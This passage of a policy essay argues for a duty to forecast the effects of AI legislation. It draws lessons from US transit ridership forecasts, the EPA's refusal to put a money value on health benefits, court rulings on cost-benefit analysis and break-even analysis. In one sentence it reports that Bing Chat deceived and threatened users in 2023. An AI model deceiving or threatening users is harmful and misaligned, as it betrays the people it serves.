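Falsifying the baseline, the forecast for the case where the bill fails, carries an even smaller expected penalty because nobody scores that forecast if the bill passes. A supporter who is 90% sure that Congress will pass the bill can raise the baseline from an honest 20% to 31% for an expected penalty of about 0.0012. That nearly quadruples the bill's apparent benefit, from 4 percentage points to 15. Manipulators of conditional markets similarly exploit the refund of trades whose condition isn't met.

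### Whether the remedies work

Federal transit officials in the United States have long tried the obvious remedies for inaccurate forecasts. After Pickrell's findings, they reviewed cities' forecasts more closely, built software that exposed faults in the cities' models, required passenger surveys, and gave every sponsor the same cost workbook. Since 2001, cities with large construction grants have also had to compare their forecasts with results after a project opens and explain the differences. The Federal Transit Administration's *Predicted Versus Actual Impacts of Capital Investment Grants Projects* (2021) brings together four official studies of ridership.

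| Study | Projects with forecasts | Average share of forecast ridership achieved | Within 20% of forecast | Below 60% of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 10 | 42% | 0 | 7 |
| 2003 | 19 | 67% | 6 | 9 |
| 2007 | 18 | 72% | 6 | 7 |
| 2020 | 27 | 92% | 13 | 2 |

Part of the large apparent improvement comes from a shorter forecast horizon, which the agency itself names as one reason. The earlier studies used forecasts for about 20 years ahead, while the 2020 study used forecasts for the year of opening, typically five to ten years ahead. For the 24 projects in the 2020 study that also had a longer-range forecast listed by the agency, actual ridership averaged only about 56% of that forecast, no better than the results in 2003 and 2007. The comparison is rough because the lines were new and may still gain passengers. For AI policy, these results support asking for forecasts that come due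 within a few years, but they are weak evidence that review and templates made long-range forecasts honest.

The agency scored the forecast in force when it signed the grant, but cities often lower their forecasts before then. For a busway in Cleveland, planners predicted 21,100 daily passengers early on and 13,500 at signing. The busway carried 14,300, so the study counts the later forecast as accurate, although the early one was almost 50% too high. Cities may have good reasons to lower a forecast, such as a smaller project. A scorer of AI bills should still grade the forecast that legislators had when they voted, and record later versions separately.

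Pickrell proposed that Washington fix its contribution according to the cost forecast that local officials had relied on when choosing a project, so the city would pay for any overrun. A legislature could copy this by capping a new licensing office's fees at the level its supporters predicted and requiring another vote to raise them. *Playing the Rail Transit Forecasting Game* proposes that consultants post a bond and return their fees if their forecasts miss by more than a set percentage. That could work for forecasts of a licence's cost, but not for a forecast of a 5% risk of disaster, because a single outcome doesn't show whether 5% was wrong.

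Forecasters' track records can be misused. The Federal Transit Administration's *Contractor Performance Assessment Report* (2007) was meant to inform cities about the quality of contractors' forecasts. But a city that wants a railway can use such a list to find an optimistic contractor instead of a careful one. Sharing the records with voters and funders, as well as the forecast's buyer, would limit this.

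Rival forecasts have the best record of the four remedies because they don't depend on anyone's good faith. Companies that must pay for a rule already limit how far officials can understate its cost. The companies covered by an AI rule will produce a well-funded rival forecast, but the people it would protect may have nobody to make one. A legislature that relies on rival forecasts would therefore need to fund one for them.

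### Leaving a number out

A forecaster can also cheat by declining to forecast. In January 2026 the EPA (2026) announced, in its analysis of a rule on new gas turbines, that it would still count tons of fine particle and ozone pollution but would not put a money value on the health benefits of reducing it until it was "confident enough in the modeling". The EPA had given its analysis of the proposed rule the usual name for such documents, *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024). It called the final version an "economic impact analysis", which normally has no section on benefits, according to Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*.

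The new rule is stricter for some turbines and looser for others. The EPA estimated that the stricter part would cost $19.4 million by 2032 and that the looser part would save $53 million to $106 million, at a 3% discount rate. To estimate the savings, it assumed that companies would build two to four large efficient turbines every five years, and valued the fuel each would save over 30 years at an assumed gas price. It put no dollar value on the pollution that either part would prevent or cause. This method will always favor loosening a rule over tightening it, regardless of the effect on pollution.

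The EPA argued that single figures gave the public a "false sense of precision" and that effects become less certain as the air gets cleaner. Critics of probabilities for AI catastrophe make the same complaint. An agency spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that not giving a money value is different from not considering health. But uncertainty is a reason to give a wide range, and Resources for the Future points out that the EPA had published ranges and tests of its assumptions for decades, under review by the National Academies and other panels. It also notes that the EPA wrote only six lines about the uncertainty of the costs. Official cost forecasts have been wrong by as much as a factor of eleven, so the costs hardly deserve more confidence than the health benefits.

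Outside researchers supplied the missing estimates. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that several finished and proposed rollbacks of pollution and climate rules would cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power plant rollback, it put the lost health benefits at more than twice the savings that the EPA had claimed. The researchers could make a rival forecast because they already had models and public data on power plants. No outsider has comparable data on frontier AI companies, so if an agency left out the benefits of an AI rule, outsiders would find it much harder to respond with their own forecast.

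### Forecasts in court

The law does little to prevent such omissions. Jeff Holmstead of the law firm Bracewell, who ran the EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, told NPR that the agency must consider both costs and benefits, but that the courts have not said exactly how (Bracewell, 2026).

In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a financial regulator, made a rule that let shareholders who had held at least 3% of a company for three years put their own board candidates in the company's voting materials. Two business lobbies, the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce, sued, and in 2011 a federal appeals court struck the rule down in *Business Roundtable v. SEC*. The judges faulted the SEC for failing to estimate what companies would spend on opposing such candidates, or to explain why it couldn't, and for presenting the costs and benefits inconsistently.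 After the ruling, opponents of a financial rule could attack the regulator's estimate of its effects instead of the rule itself.

In 2015 the legal scholar John Coates tested whether regulators could meet such a demand. He worked through six financial rules, including limits on banks' trading and new bank capital requirements, and concluded that nobody could produce precise and reliable figures for their costs and benefits. The effects depended on how a few large firms would react and on how often financial crises happen. The effects of licensing frontier AI also depend on the reactions of a few large firms and the frequency of crises, so a court that applied the 2011 standard strictly could strike down almost any licensing rule.

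The Cato Institute describes a bill, the Regulatory Accountability Act, that would let judges reject an agency's figures unless "substantial evidence" supports them. Judges now ask only whether the agency was arbitrary. Cato wants stricter review because agencies have a strong incentive to "sell" their rules, and OSHA's doubled baseline shows that this concern is fair. Cato also suggests moving the analysts to a separate body, perhaps a branch of the Congressional Budget Office, which would address the same incentive without giving every opponent a new ground for a lawsuit.

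Researchers disagree about whether duties to analyse slow regulators down, an effect critics call "ossification". In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that OSHA's safety standards had taken more than seven years on average. But in studies published in 2010 and 2012, the legal scholar Jason Webb Yackee and the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee examined decades of federal rules and found little sign that procedural duties had greatly reduced the number of rules or their speed. The findings are compatible, because a government-wide average can hide a few agencies with unusually heavy duties, and the records omit rules that officials never proposed because they expected to lose in court.

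An AI regulator would probably resemble OSHA more than the average agency, since it would face rich companies and disputed science. A rule that took seven years to make would arrive after the systems it was written for were no longer in use. Seven years before December 2026, OpenAI's most advanced language model was GPT-2, which could barely stay on one subject for a page.

### Benefits that nobody can measure

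Break-even analysis is the usual response to a demand for a benefit estimate that nobody has. The analyst calculates how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost, and officials then judge whether a benefit of that size is plausible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, recommends it for such cases.

For a licensing law, the calculation divides the yearly cost by the damage from the disaster it should prevent:

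> required cut in yearly risk = yearly cost of the rule ÷ damage from one disaster

If the law costs $200 million a year and the disaster would do $1 trillion in damage, the law must lower the yearly risk by 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000, to break even. People who disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 5% might still agree that a licence would lower it by that much.

The same arithmetic can also weaken a supporter's case. The forecast for the MONITOR Act was a cut of three percentage points in the chance of a cyberattack that does $500 million in damage. At that level of damage, the benefit is worth $15 million over the whole period, which would hardly cover the cost of a licensing office. To justify the Act, the supporter must believe either that such attacks would often be far more destructive or that the Act would also prevent something worse, and should forecast that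 instead.

The weakness of break-even analysis is that an official who declares that the benefit probably exceeds the threshold has already made a rough estimate. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, legal scholars at the University of Chicago, argue that agencies should state their best guess and improve it as evidence arrives. Their rule is better for a duty to forecast, because a stated guess can be compared with later results, unlike a bare "plausible". But where a court can punish a bad guess, an agency has good reason to prefer break-even analysis. Legislators who want honest guesses would have to protect them, for instance by barring lawsuits over any forecast that came with a range and its reasons.

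### The quarrel over evidence in AI policy

In AI policy, the argument takes the form of a demand for evidence. Members of Congress who opposed California's SB 1047 wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The investor Martin Casado wants no new kind of regulation until people understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply that industries used such demands to delay action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, which they call the "Deny and Delay Playbook". They print the letter from Congress beside 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper on climate, and invite readers to guess which is which.

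The resemblance is striking, but it is weak evidence about motives, since a person with honest doubts would write much the same sentences. A duty to forecast would be more useful than guessing at motives, because anyone who wants to wait for evidence would have to say what evidence they expect, by when, and how much it would change their view. People still quote the industry's $1,500 forecast for sulphur dioxide because it was a number and it was wrong, but a plea for more research contains no forecast that could be checked later.

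Casper and colleagues make a better argument, which is that AI companies hold evidence outsiders need to forecast failures well. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, a web assistant, sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it. A disclosure law is the way to get that information. If a legislature refuses to pass one until somebody proves that it will help, it may never get that proof.

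The paper also criticises a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, whose seventeen authors want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy". Five of them had company affiliations that the article did not list, though it later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. The two sides partly agree, since many people who want evidence first also support rules that produce it, such as testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and legal protection for outside researchers who probe a company's models.

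A duty to forecast can likewise be lighter for rules that gather information and are easy to repeal. The proposer of such a rule could just predict what it will reveal, for example that companies will report at least 20 incidents in the first year that the public didn't know about. A proposal to ban or license whole classes of models would need the full pair of forecasts, with ranges. The current lack of good data would then weigh against the ban or licensing rule without blocking the rule that would supply the data.

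### A forecast for doing nothing

A duty that falls only on people who propose rules favours those who want no rule. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was as much a decision as signing it would have been, and an even-handed duty would have required him to forecast what would happen over the next few years without the bill.

Nobody can write a forecast for every law that a legislature fails to pass, but a single baseline would cover most of them. Each year, a body like the Congressional Budget Office could publish probabilities for a fixed list of outcomes if no new federal AI law passes. Supporters and opponents of a bill would then argue about how far it would move those probabilities, and neither side could invent a convenient baseline. Forecasts of inaction are also the easiest to score. Congress rejects or ignores nearly every bill, so after a few years the baseline would have a track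 record, while most forecasts for particular bills would have lapsed.

Anyone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the burden of proof will reject equal treatment on principle, but can still accept the baseline because it doesn't require anyone to act. The remaining danger is that an administration can change what an agency counts, as the EPA's change of method shows. The baseline would therefore be safer with a body that answers to Congress as a whole, and safer still if the law fixed the list of outcomes.

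### Whether anyone acts on forecasts

All of this effort is wasted if decisions don't depend on the forecasts. Pickrell found that officials in the eight cities often revised their forecasts for the worse after choosing a railway, but never reconsidered the choice. In Portland, four local governments voted unanimously in 1978 for the most ambitious light rail option. Two years later, the expected construction cost had risen by 22%, the expected operating cost had nearly doubled, and the ridership forecast had fallen by nearly a third. None of the four discussed the decision again in public. A project had to look cost-effective to qualify for federal money, so cities needed a favorable forecast to qualify but had no use for it afterward.

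*Urban rail transit projects*, his government report, gives more reason for hope, suggesting that accurate forecasts might have led officials to choose other projects. Both can be true, since a better forecast might have mattered before the vote but clearly did not after it. The evidence from regulation is not much more encouraging. In 2008, the economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the effect of economic analysis on American rules and found little evidence that it had improved them substantially, partly because much of the analysis was poor. The analysis of lead in petrol looks like an exception.

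Predictions about AI seem to have had even less influence on policy. In his 2025 essay *Powerless Predictions*, Leicht argues that people concerned about advanced AI produce sophisticated forecasts of its progress but ignore them when they campaign. On his account, advocates in 2023 failed to foresee that economic interests would turn governments away from safety summits, that a close link with one party would put President Biden's executive order at risk, and that compute thresholds would become less precise, which he thinks contributed to the veto of SB 1047. He gives examples but no systematic comparison, and these developments were easier to see as predictable in 2025 than in 2023. Still, the later history of pacing fits his view that events create opportunities for policy. Amodei called for a slowdown after the break-in at Hugging Face, not when the forecasts Leicht praises were published.

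Leicht wants each policy organisation to bet on one specific prediction, such as mass job losses arriving before any catastrophe, and to choose its allies, staff and proposals accordingly. He accepts that a group whose bet fails may become nearly obsolete, and relies on other groups having bet differently. Forecasts would then matter a great deal to these organisations, but each would also have a strong reason to defend its prediction after the evidence had turned against it, just as the cities defended their railways. The plan works only if funders track how the predictions turn out and move their money away from groups whose bets have failed.
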